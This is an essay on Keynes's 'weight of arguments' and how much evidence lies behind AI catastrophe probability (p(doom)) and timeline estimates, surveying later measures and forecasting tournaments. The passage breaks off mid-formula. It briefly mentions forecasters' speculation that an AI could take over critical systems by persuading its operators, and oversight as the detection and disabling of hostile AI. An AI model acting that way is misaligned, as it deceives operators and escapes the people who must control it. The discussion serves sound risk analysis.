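# Keynes's weight of evidence and trust in AI risk probability estimates

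## What Keynes meant by the weight of an argument

In *A Treatise on Probability*, John Maynard Keynes (1921) used the "weight" of an argument to mean the amount of relevant evidence it rests on, whichever way that evidence points. He wanted to distinguish how much evidence there is from how far it favours a conclusion. The distinction bears on current arguments about artificial intelligence, in which some people put a number on the chance of a catastrophe and others reply that nobody knows enough to justify one. Few of them cite Keynes, though many make a similar point.

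Suppose two people each say there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. One is a researcher who has studied the question for three years, and the other is a dinner guest who first heard it a minute ago. Each has stated a *credence*, or subjective probability, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1. A credence in this particular claim is informally called *p(doom)*. The same people may also offer an *AI timeline*, which is a probability distribution over, or best guess at, the date when AI reaches a stated level of ability. The researcher and the guest have the same p(doom), but most listeners would feel that their answers differ in some way, and Keynes's word for that difference is weight.

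### Probability as a relation to evidence

Keynes thought of a probability as a logical relation between a conclusion and a stated body of evidence, not as a credence. If knowing the evidence *h* justifies a certain degree of belief in the conclusion *a*, that degree is the probability of *a* on *h*. Keynes wrote this as *a/h*, and a modern textbook would write P(*a* | *h*). So no claim is probable or improbable on its own. Keynes compared this with distance. A town can only be three miles away from somewhere, and a person who calls it "three miles away" leaves out the starting point because everyone present knows it.

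Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, explains the idea through deductive logic. A valid argument stays valid even if its premises are false, because validity concerns only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Keynes extended this to arguments that fall short of proof. For example, "It will probably rain tomorrow" is short for an argument whose premises (the weather report, the falling air pressure) the speaker has left out, and whether those premises make rain probable does not depend on anyone's opinion. Subjectivists disagree, because they think a probability is just somebody's degree of belief, subject to a few rules of consistency.

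On Keynes's view, the dinner guest's 10% can be a mistake before anyone learns what AI does, if the little that the guest knows supports some other figure. It may also support no figure at all, since Keynes held, as Peden notes, that many probabilities have no exact numerical value. The clearest exceptions come from what he called the Principle of Indifference: if exactly one of *n* alternatives of the same form must be true, none of them divides into further alternatives of that form, and the evidence favours none over another, each has probability 1/*n*. Dice and cards can meet these conditions, but it is hard to see how the future of AI could. Keynes might therefore have rejected the assumption, in the example of the two forecasters, that 10% is the right sort of answer.

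### The balance of the evidence and its amount

In Chapter VI of the *Treatise*, "The Weight of Arguments", Keynes wrote that new evidence raises the probability of a conclusion if it is favourable and lowers it if it is unfavourable. In both cases we have "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion", which he called an increase in weight. Probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, which Keynes likened to their difference, while weight depends on the total amount, which he likened to their sum.

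The probability and weight of an argument can move in opposite directions. *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* (Peden 2018) gives the example of someone who hears a forecast of a calm day tomorrow. The probability of wind falls, but the weight of the argument about wind rises because the person now has more relevant evidence. Keynes assigned the lowest weight to cases where a person understands a claim but has no other evidence about it. Each relevant piece of evidence adds weight, though it may raise or lower the probability.

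The weight of an argument can also change while the probability stays the same. Keynes illustrated this with two cases of drawing a ball from an urn. In the first, we know that the urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers. In the second, we do not know the proportion, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 in both cases, but the argument for 1/2 has more weight in the first.

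Shrinking the urn to two balls makes the arithmetic easy. Let *h* be the evidence that each ball is, independently, as likely to be black as white. The urn then holds two white balls with probability 1/4, one of each colour with probability 1/2, and two black balls with probability 1/4. The probability of drawing white is 1/2. Now add information in steps:

- On learning only that the urn holds at least one white ball, we can strike out the all-black case, and the probability of drawing white rises to 2/3.
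- On learning only that it holds at least one black ball, we can strike out the all-white case, and the probability falls to 1/3.
- On learning both, we know that there is one of each, and the probability is 1/2 again.

We learn exactly what is in the urn from the two pieces of information together, but someone who looked only at the probability would conclude that we had learned nothing. Cases like this are why Keynes needed a strict definition of relevance. He counted evidence as relevant if any part of it bears on the conclusion, even if the parts cancel and leave the probability unchanged.

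That definition makes it nearly trivial to claim that new relevant evidence always raises weight, since Keynes himself said that calling evidence relevant is the same as saying it increases the weight. Peden objects that Keynes presupposed the rule and never defended it, and several later philosophers reject it. Part of the problem is that Keynes described weight in two ways, as a balance between relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance at the start of the chapter and as the amount of relevant evidence at the end. Brekel (2022), in *A very confusing problem*, finds two workable interpretations in the chapter and defends the "relative" one, which comes from the economist Jochen Runde. The choice matters when someone learns a new fact and realises from it how much more there is to find out. They have more evidence, but their knowledge may not have grown relative to their ignorance.

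### Which weights can be compared

Keynes wrote V(*a/h*) for the weight of the argument from evidence *h* to conclusion *a*. He gave no way to calculate this weight, but he offered rules for saying that one weight is greater than another or that two are equal. These rules cover only some cases.

The main rule concerns added evidence. If *k* is relevant to *a*, then

V(*a/hk*) > V(*a/h*),

where *hk* means *h* and *k* together. If *k* is irrelevant, the two weights are equal. This rule reaches further than its counterpart for probability. Keynes thought we could always say whether a single new fact raises or lowers a probability, but that a mixture of favourable and unfavourable facts might leave us unable to compare the old probability with the new one. A mixture raises the weight regardless.

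A claim and its negation have equal weight on the same evidence:

V(*a/h*) = V(not-*a/h*).

Keynes held that the evidence bearing on a claim has the same weight for its negation, because whatever brings us nearer to proving the claim brings us equally near to disproving the negation. Keynes did not apply this rule to AI risk, but it implies that low weight alone is no reason to think a catastrophe unlikely. If a p(doom) of 10% rests on thin evidence, so does the 90% chance that all goes well.

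Alternatives that the Principle of Indifference makes equally probable also have equal weight, and this rule can be combined with the rule that a proposition and its negation have equal weight. Suppose exactly one of three suspects, Alice, Bob and Carol, is guilty, and the evidence favours none of them. "Alice did it" and "Bob did it" have equal weight by indifference. "Alice did it" also has the same weight as its negation, "Bob or Carol did it". So "Bob did it" and "Bob or Carol did it" have equal weight, although their probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. But equal probability does not guarantee equal weight. One of three burglary suspects and one of three fraud suspects may each have a 1/3 probability of being guilty, based on very different amounts of evidence.

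Keynes denied that a claim has less weight than a simpler one on the same evidence merely because it is more complicated. The claim "*a* and *b*" is further from proof than *a* is, but nearer to disproof. If the evidence shows that a fair die has been thrown, "the result is both even and odd" is certainly false, whereas "the result is even" could be true or false, so the argument about the first claim has the greater weight.

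The weights of two arguments can always be compared when the arguments have the same conclusion and one rests on all the evidence in the other and something more. Otherwise, Keynes held, it will often be impossible to say which has more weight. So the researcher's 10% has more weight than the guest's if the researcher knows everything relevant that the guest knows and more, which is plausible after three years of study. If the guest were instead a historian who had spent three years studying how states handled nuclear weapons, the comparison might have no answer, because the two would have studied different things and Keynes supplied no common unit for measuring their evidence.

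### Two things weight is not

Keynes rejected the view, which he associated with the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, that more evidence makes a stated probability more likely to be the true one. So although it is natural to say that the researcher's 10% is more likely to be right, Keynes would not have put it that way.

Suppose a doctor knows that a patient has a cough and a fever, and that this evidence gives influenza a probability of 1/5. A negative test then lowers the probability to 1/20. The first figure is still the probability of influenza given only the cough and the fever, just as a town three miles from a walker's starting point is still three miles from there when the walker arrives. The second is the probability given the test result as well. Each is a relation between a conclusion and some evidence, and each is correct unless the doctor made an error in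 judgment or arithmetic. Learning later that the patient does have influenza would not refute either figure.

The argument depends on the theory of probability behind it. Anyone who takes a probability to be a credence will find it less persuasive, since a credence belongs to a person and is not tied to one fixed set of premises. The argument still allows that people who investigate tend to make better guesses than people who do not. Keynes denied only that a probability based on slight evidence is a poor measurement of some true probability that a fuller inquiry would measure better.

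Keynes was equally firm that weight is not *probable error*, an old statistical measure of spread. When we estimate a quantity, the probable error is the distance from its most probable value that the truth is as likely as not to exceed. Evidence often shrinks this distance. In the two-ball urn, if we replace the ball after every draw and don't know the contents, the long-run share of white could be 0, 1/2 or 1. Once we know that there is one ball of each colour, we should expect a share of 1/2. Keynes accepted that in scientific work of this kind a small probable error may be a good practical sign of high weight.

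But the connection can fail. A historian wants to date a letter and has these probabilities for the year:

| Year | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1641 | 16% | 40% |
| 1642 | 20% | 0% |
| 1643 | 40% | 0% |
| 1644 | 12% | 30% |
| 1645 | 12% | 30% |

Suppose a historian dating a letter thinks the most probable year is 1643, with a probable error of one year. The historian then learns that the writer, who wrote the letter at home, spent 1642 and 1643 at sea. The most probable year is now 1641, and the probable error is three years. The historian knows more, but the spread has widened. (The figures are invented, but Keynes made the point with a similar example.) The same can happen with AI timelines. Someone who has studied the evidence closely may give a wide range because it points to two periods far apart, while someone who has hardly looked at it may give a narrow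 one.

### Keynes's doubts

Keynes separated weight from probability, but he opened the chapter by admitting that, after much thought, he was still uncertain how important the question of weight was. Near the end, he granted that a person deciding what to do should, it seemed, consider weight as well as probability. But he found it hard to think of a clear example and was not sure that the theory had "much practical significance".

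Keynes also had difficulty saying when to stop gathering evidence. The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli held that we must use all the information we have when judging a probability. Keynes asked whether we should add a second maxim, for which he cited John Locke, that we should also get all the information we can. When we know little and can easily learn more, it is often best to do so. At some point more inquiry is no longer worth the trouble, but Keynes found "no evident principle" for deciding when. He left this unresolved, as a very confusing problem. *On Keynes's conception of the Weight of Evidence* traces his hesitation about the practical relevance of weight to this stopping problem. That seems right but incomplete, since the missing example also troubled him and he mentioned it first.

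He tried again in chapter XXVI, which deals with conduct. If two courses of action offer equal probabilities of success, should we prefer the one about which we know more? He called the question highly perplexing and leaned towards yes. He even wrote down a coefficient by which one might multiply the value of a possible good:

*c* = 2*pw* / ((1 + *q*)(1 + *w*)),

where *p* is the probability of obtaining the good, *q* is 1 − *p*, and *w* is the weight on a scale from 0 to 1. The coefficient is 1 when success is certain and the weight is full, and 0 when either *p* or *w* is 0. At an even chance it is 1/3 with full weight and 2/15 with a weight of 1/4, so thinner evidence would make the same chance worth less. Keynes called the formula conventional and did not believe that the solution lay in formulas of this sort. He had, after all, no method for finding *w*.

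Keynes returned to weight fifteen years later in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He wrote in chapter 12 that it would be foolish to let very uncertain matters count for much in forming expectations. In a footnote, he explained, "By 'very uncertain' I do not mean the same thing as 'very improbable'", and referred the reader to his chapter on weight. He was now writing about investment, and observed that anyone estimating what a railway or a copper mine will earn in ten years' time has to admit to having little knowledge to base the estimate on, and sometimes none. Investors' decisions therefore depend on both their best forecast and their confidence in it. Cambridge Judge Business School's *probability risk and uncertainty* describes him as linking low evidential weight with low confidence.

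Weight and confidence are related but not identical. In 1936 Keynes explained confidence in terms of how likely we think our best forecast is to turn out quite wrong. Somebody who knows that an urn holds one white ball and one black ball has all the evidence the urn can provide about the next draw, but still expects a forecast of "white" to be wrong half the time.

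## Later attempts to define and measure weight

Keynes had no unit for weight, and several people have since tried to supply one. Two other quantities measure how far evidence favours a claim, although their names suggest that they measure weight.

### Misleading names

Statisticians usually use "weight of evidence" in the sense that I. J. Good gave it. Good had worked with Alan Turing on German codes in the Second World War, where they needed a running score for each guess. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, defines the weight that evidence *E* provides for a hypothesis *H* as

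W(*H*:*E*) = log [P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not-*H*)].

The ratio inside the brackets is the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Adding W to the logarithm of the old odds gives the logarithm of the new odds.

Suppose a die is either fair or loaded so that it lands on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so it doubles the odds that the die is loaded, while any other result multiplies them by 4/5. In Turing's unit, the deciban, a six is worth about +3 and any other result about −1. One six and three other results add up to roughly zero, even though we have seen four throws. Good's measure gives the balance of evidence for and against a claim, whereas Keynes wanted to measure the total amount of evidence.

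Good knew this. When the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld raised Keynes's chapter in discussion, Good answered that Keynes had put all the weights in one pan of the scales, whichever side they favoured, and called the concept "crummy". Anyone who insisted on a number for it could add the absolute values of Good's own weights. The four throws would then score 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6. But this total depends on how we divide the evidence. If we treat the four throws as one piece, the score is close to zero again.

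The other quantity bears Keynes's name. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, apply to AI a method for judging such arguments that Bloomfield and Rushby developed. One of its measures of "weight of evidence" for a claim *C* is

Keynes(*C*, *E*) = log [P(*C* | *E*) / P(*C*)].

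The measure usefully isolates what the tests added, since a claim may be probable only because it was already probable before any testing. But it doesn't measure Keynes's weight. In the two-ball urn, learning that there is one ball of each colour increases the weight but leaves the probability of white at 1/2, so the "Keynes" measure is log 1, which is zero. Good's measure is also zero.

Good objected to this formula even as a measure of support, because it gives a rise in probability from 1% to 2% the same score as a rise from 50% to certainty.

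### Resilience

Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, used the same feature of probability to object to Keynes and others who treat probability as a matter of rational belief. He called this objection the paradox of ideal evidence. In Peden's version, we know nothing about a coin and give a probability of 0.5 to heads on a future toss. We then learn that 1,500 of 3,000 other tosses landed heads. The probability is still 0.5, although we now have a great deal of evidence.

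Peden separates two complaints in this, one of which concerns relevance. On the usual definition, evidence is relevant to a claim only if it changes the claim's probability, which would make 3,000 tosses of the coin irrelevant to the next one. Keynes meant his stricter definition, which looks at the parts of the evidence, to handle such cases, but the philosopher Rudolf Carnap showed that it counts almost anything as relevant. For example, "There is a planet beyond Pluto" entails "There is a planet beyond Pluto or dark energy exists", and that weaker statement raises the probability that dark energy exists. Keynes's definition therefore counts the statement about the planet as relevant to whether dark energy exists.

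Popper's other complaint was that a single probability cannot distinguish having no evidence from having evenly balanced evidence. The philosopher James Joyce answered it in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), which explicitly uses Keynes's concept of weight. Joyce adds a third property of a body of evidence to Keynes's balance and weight. He calls it specificity, which is how far the evidence singles out one credence. Balance shows up in the credence itself. Weight tends to show up in the credence's *resilience*, or how little we expect new evidence to move it, and specificity in how narrow a range of credences the evidence allows. Popper's 3,000 tosses add weight without changing the balance, so the credence in heads stays at 0.5, but it would now take many more tosses to shift it.

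An older example, from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, illustrates this with numbers. Peirce imagined a bag of red and black beans in unknown proportion. One person has drawn 2 beans and another 1,000, and each found that half were red. Suppose both put each bean back after drawing it and began by treating every proportion of red as equally probable (a *uniform prior*). After *r* reds in *n* draws, the probability that the next bean is red is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

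| Draws so far | Probability of red | After one more red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red in 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| 500 red in 1,000 | 501/1,002 = 0.5 | 502/1,003 ≈ 0.5005 |

The person with 1,000 beans would have to draw 251 reds in a row to reach 0.6. A black bean would lower each credence as much as a red one would raise it, so neither person should expect their credence to end up higher or lower. Resilience concerns only the size of the movement.

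Resilience has a serious weakness as a measure of weight, because it depends on the person's starting point as well as on the evidence. Someone who has drawn no beans, but begins almost sure that the bag is half red, may also have a credence of 0.5 that one red bean moves only to 0.5005. This credence is resilient because the person is stubborn. Joyce was not writing about AI, but a p(doom) that hardly moves from one year to the next may likewise rest on either a lot of evidence or a closed mind.

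A credence can also be resilient to one kind of evidence but not to another. If we know that a coin is fair, records of its past tosses won't change our credence that the next toss will land heads, but seeing the result will change it to 0 or 1.

Resilience can fall as evidence comes in. Someone who has drawn eight beans, all red, has a credence of 0.9 that the next will be red, and should expect the next draw to move that credence by about 0.016 on average. If that bean is black, the credence drops to 0.82 and the expected movement from the following draw rises to about 0.025, so the credence is less resilient despite the extra evidence. Keynes's rule that relevant evidence always adds weight therefore holds if weight is measured by the number of beans drawn, but not if it is measured by resilience.

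### The width of a range

In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed measuring weight with an *imprecise probability*, a range of values such as 0.2 to 0.6 in place of a single number. Peden defends the proposal as a measure of Keynes's concept, in the form

weight = 1 − (upper bound − lower bound).

An exact probability has a weight of 1, and the range from 0 to 1 has a weight of 0.

Kyburg took his ranges from known frequencies. In Popper's example, we begin with no information about how often the coin lands heads, so the probability of heads is the whole range from 0 to 1. If we can infer from the 3,000 tosses that the long-run frequency lies between 0.47 and 0.53, the probability becomes that range and the weight rises from 0 to 0.94. Two people who accept the same evidence and describe it in the same language must have the same range, so the bean-drawer's stubbornness doesn't increase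 the weight.

Some other theories of imprecise probability cannot produce this result. If we represent complete ignorance by every possible probability at once and update each of them on the evidence, the range can stay at 0 to 1 however many tosses we see. Kyburg avoids this by reading the new range directly from the frequency, but his method therefore requires one. For a claim such as "AI will cause human extinction by 2100", where it is hard to say which past cases would count, his measure could easily give the researcher and the dinner guest the same weight of 0.

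Peden then uses the measure against Keynes's claim that relevant evidence always raises weight. An urn holds 100 lottery tickets, 10 of them blue, and someone is about to draw one. The probability of blue is exactly 0.1, so the weight is 1. We then learn that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where the proportion of blue tickets is somewhere between 0.2 and 1. Under Kyburg's rules, we prefer information about the narrower group when it conflicts with information about the wider one. The probability therefore becomes the range from 0.2 to 1, and the weight falls to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 even though the new information is relevant.

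The example also shows an oddity in Kyburg's system. The new range replaces the old figure only because 0.1 lies outside it. If we had instead learned that the proportion at the top was between 0.05 and 1, a vaguer range that includes 0.1, Kyburg would have kept the more precise figure of 0.1, and the weight would have stayed at 1.

Weatherson (2001), in *Keynes, Uncertainty and Interest Rates*, gives a more natural example of new evidence lowering weight. Before the betting starts in a simple game of poker, a player can work out the chance that an opponent, Monica, holds a straight. Then Monica bets high and her face twitches. She may have a strong hand or she may be bluffing, and the player can no longer put an exact number on the chance of a straight. The weight of the player's evidence has fallen according to Weatherson's formula, which is the same as Peden's. Weatherson offers the formula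 as the best way to make sense of what Keynes wrote about uncertainty.

Both philosophers conclude, as Runde had on other grounds, that Keynes was wrong to say that weight always rises. But the tickets and the poker game could equally count against the formula. A player who has watched Monica bet has more relevant evidence than one who has not. The player no longer has an exact answer, which Joyce would call a loss of specificity.

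Peden replies that "quantity of evidence" is ambiguous. It can mean how many relevant statements we have or how much they tell us about the claim when taken together, and he thinks Keynes meant the latter. This reading is hard to reconcile with Keynes's remark that calling evidence relevant is the same as saying that it increases the weight. The width of a range is worth knowing, but these cases better support the view that width differs from the amount of evidence than the view that Keynes was wrong about the amount.

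A difficulty also arises at the other end of the scale, where the probability is exact. The weight is then 1, and no further evidence can raise it. If we already accept that exactly half of all tosses of a certain type of coin land heads, a thousand more tests add no weight. Peden answers that such tests make our existing evidence more reliable and that reliability is separate from weight, but Keynes's rules do not include this distinction.

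### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, is the most direct attempt to apply a measure of this kind to AI risk. Lohn does not mention Keynes, but he makes the similar point that a single probability does not show how much of it comes from ignorance. He takes his tools from *Dempster–Shafer theory*, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

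Lohn begins with a six-sided die of which we have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. Going by these faces alone, we might put the chance of a star on the next roll at 1/3. We know of only one star among the six faces, so the *Belief* in a star, which is the support for it, is 1/6. Two faces are blank, so the *Plausibility* of a star, which is one minus the support against it, is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 is our ignorance about the hidden faces.

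Lohn proposes that experts assess the risk of an AI catastrophe with a triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*] of numbers that add up to 1. *C* is their certainty that it will happen, *N* is their certainty that it will not, and *I* is their ignorance. Belief is *C* and Plausibility is *C* + *I*. Keynes likened weight to a sum like *C* + *N*. Because *C* + *N* is a share of a whole that includes ignorance, it is closest to the relative reading of weight that Brekel defends.

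Lohn converts back to a probability with the rule *C*/(*C* + *N*), which leaves ignorance out. The table shows the results for the die and for three triplets that Lohn considers for an expert who says "0.25". That figure comes from a forecasting study in which a group worried about AI gave it as the probability of extinction by 2100. The last column shows the results of splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, a common alternative in Dempster–Shafer theory.

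| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | *C*/(*C* + *N*) | Ignorance split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] (the die) | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |

An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and finds the evidence three to one against catastrophe. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows almost nothing, but finds the same ratio in the little evidence there is. Lohn is right that a policymaker should want to know which expert is speaking. But the two have the same probability only under his rule. If the ignorance is split evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the second expert's probability is 0.499, about twice the first's, so the probability alone would distinguish them.

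The rule also has stranger results. Lohn suggests that some experts who say "0.25" may be reporting Belief, as in [0.25, 0, 0.75]. His rule turns that triplet into a probability of 1 because the second value is 0, and it would do the same for [0.001, 0, 0.999]. The rule is also very sensitive when ignorance is high. Moving one thousandth from ignorance to *C* in [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.4. A probability that changes this much after such a small shift has very little resilience, so Lohn's triplets and Joyce's account agree on this point.

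Weatherson objects to Dempster–Shafer theory itself. In his example, a governor picks one of three prisoners at random for a pardon. One prisoner asks a guard to name another prisoner who will not be pardoned. The guard can always do this, and names one. Whichever name the guard gives, the theory raises the asking prisoner's probability of a pardon from 1/3 to 1/2. It seems absurd that the prisoner could have predicted that rise before asking.

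Lohn acknowledges that his numbers are as hard to obtain as probabilities. Experts would still be making "attempts to quantify the unknowable". They might do this worse than they estimate probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities, or better, if it is easier to judge how reliable a source is than whether its claim is true. Lohn mainly wants to make communication clearer, and he recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. Those two questions seem useful even to someone who distrusts the arithmetic.

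### Where the measures agree and where they come apart

The three approaches agree when the evidence is all of one kind and keeps pointing the same way, such as repeated draws from a bag that keep coming out half red. With more draws, the credence becomes more resilient, the range narrows and the ignorance shrinks.

They differ when evidence conflicts. In a case of Seidenfeld's that Peden discusses, we want to know whether the volume of a hollow cube lies within certain limits. We first fill the cube with liquid and measure the liquid, which gives a probability of 0.01 to 0.03 that the volume is within the limits. Then we measure a rod cut to the length of an edge, which gives 0.97 to 0.99. We have no record of how often the volume lies within the limits when the methods disagree like this, so Kyburg's range has to cover both results, from 0.01 to 0.99.

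We can apply belief functions to the cube by treating the ends of each range as Belief and Plausibility, though Lohn warns that these values don't always behave as bounds on a probability. We can then combine the measurements with either of two rules that Lohn uses for experts who disagree about catastrophe. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part and scales up what remains, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. For resilience, we assume that each measurement is right 98% of the time, that the errors are independent, and that we began at 0.5.

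| | After the liquid | After the liquid and the rod |
|---|---|---|
| Expected movement from a third measurement | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Kyburg's weight | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| *C* + *N* by Yager's rule | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| *C* + *N* by Dempster's rule | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Only Dempster's rule gives Keynes's result that the rod added weight, and it would never show a loss of weight, because combining evidence by that rule can never increase ignorance. On the other measures, picking up the rod left us less well informed. In 1968 Kyburg restricted his measure to evidence "of the same sort", a restriction that Peden drops. The cube example suggests that Kyburg was right to be cautious. But under his restriction, the AI researcher and the historian of nuclear weapons would be as hard to compare as they are on Keynes's account.

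## How much evidence lies behind AI risk and timeline estimates

The claim that AI risk estimates have little weight is a factual claim about how much evidence exists, whichever measure of weight we prefer. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend it at length in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They do not mention Keynes, but they make a similar point. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence, and they think people should treat p(doom) the same way.

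### Past cases, theory and judgment

A forecaster can support a probability with past cases, a theory or personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI can rest only on judgment.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. These drivers form a *reference class*, a set of past cases that supplies a frequency for a new one. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, and two sensible choices might give estimates that differ by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, defends the method even for events that look unique. A Greek exit from the euro, for example, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, the proposed reference classes include extinctions of animal species,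 the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

That seems a little too strong, since they also say that uniqueness is a matter of degree and acknowledge that past technical breakthroughs offer qualitative insight. On Keynes's view, such cases could add some weight to the evidence without determining a numerical probability.

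A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones occur. They can also work out, partly from nuclear test data, how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is the assumption that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on loss of control.

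That leaves judgment, which they think only lets forecasters avoid explaining themselves. In effect, they think every forecaster is like Lohn's expert who reports almost total ignorance.

Their nearest link to Keynes is a paper they recommend at the end, *Analytic Confidence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser 2014). It distinguishes three things an intelligence analyst might mean by "confidence": how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable opinion ranges, and how far the estimate would respond to new information. All three differ from the probability, and each can vary without the others. For example, an analyst might put the chance that a missile is in a certain shed at 60% when the only source is an informant of doubtful honesty, reasonable colleagues' estimates range from 30% to 80%, and a satellite photograph due tomorrow may settle the matter. Without the photograph, the evidence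 would be just as poor and opinion just as wide, but the estimate would no longer be responsive.

The range of opinion resembles the width of an imprecise probability, and responsiveness to new evidence is roughly the opposite of resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that AI extinction forecasts rest on weak evidence and range too widely. They also suspect that little evidence could arrive to change anyone's mind, which would make a p(doom) resilient only because there is little new evidence to test it.

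### The 2022 tournament

Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI or another risk, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of forecasting short-term questions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone and then joined groups made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters. The organisers later paired each superforecaster group with a specialist group, and the merged groups debated again and submitted new forecasts.

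The AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within the groups. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Months of argument changed few minds, even though participants could earn money for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found ordinary speculation, such as AI taking over critical systems by persuading their operators, and no quantitative models of how disaster would follow from powerful AI.

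The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score such forecasts, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the published medians will anchor participants' answers if the exercise is repeated. Forecasts could then converge without any new evidence, and a measure of weight based only on the width of their range would increase.

They add that anyone who relies on these numbers should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research found that trained forecasters do better than subject specialists. Later results on AI give that advice less support. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers examined the 38 questions (out of 172) that had known answers. Four of these concerned AI test results, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

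| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. A superforecaster whose low p(doom) depended on expecting slow progress now has a reason to raise it. But these were only four questions, and across all 38 the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on existential risk. So the record so far gives little reason to prefer either estimate, 3% or 0.38%, over the other.

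### Why a longer record may not help

Even a far longer record might not reveal that a forecaster overestimates rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, here called Fay and Gus. Fay always states the true probability. Gus does the same but never goes below 1%, so he gives 1% to an event with a one in a million chance. They ask how many forecasts it would take to have a 95% chance that Fay scores better, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

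The number of forecasts needed depends on the scoring rule. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the number is on the order of 10⁸ under the log score and 10¹² under the Brier score.

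These figures assume that Fay and Gus answer different questions, so that luck in the questions swamps Gus's small error. On the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is at least 1%, and most of the luck cancels out. The number needed is then about

1.645² × variance ÷ (average gap)²,

where the gap is Fay's lead per question and 1.645 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence in one direction. If Gus's floor is *e*, the average gap under the log score is *e*²/4 and the variance is also about *e*²/4. With *e* = 0.01, that makes about 108,000 questions. Under the Brier score the gap is *e*³/3 and the variance about *e*⁴/3, which makes about 81,000.

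We can see why it takes so many questions by looking at 100,000 of them. Only about 1,000 have a true probability below 1%, and only about five of those events happen. Under the log score, Fay gains roughly 5 points from the events that don't happen, because she was surer they wouldn't, and loses roughly 2.5 on the five that do. One or two more rare events could erase much of her lead.

No forecaster will answer 100,000 questions with known outcomes. But Fay and Gus agree on almost all of those questions, and a contest restricted to events with true probabilities below 1% could distinguish them with about 1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of error undetectable. However, someone would have to know in advance which events were that rare. Even if Fay proved better at forecasting dam failures and asteroid impacts, we would still have to decide whether her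 skill extended to AI, which is the reference class problem again.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to enter AI safety or take up forecasting. Low weight alone doesn't support this suspicion, since an estimate based on little evidence could be too high or too low.

### Breaking the question into parts

Some philosophers have tried to improve on a bare guess by dividing p(doom) into smaller questions. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

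- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Doom requires all four to fail. Writing them as *T*, *C*, *A* and *O*, the probability is

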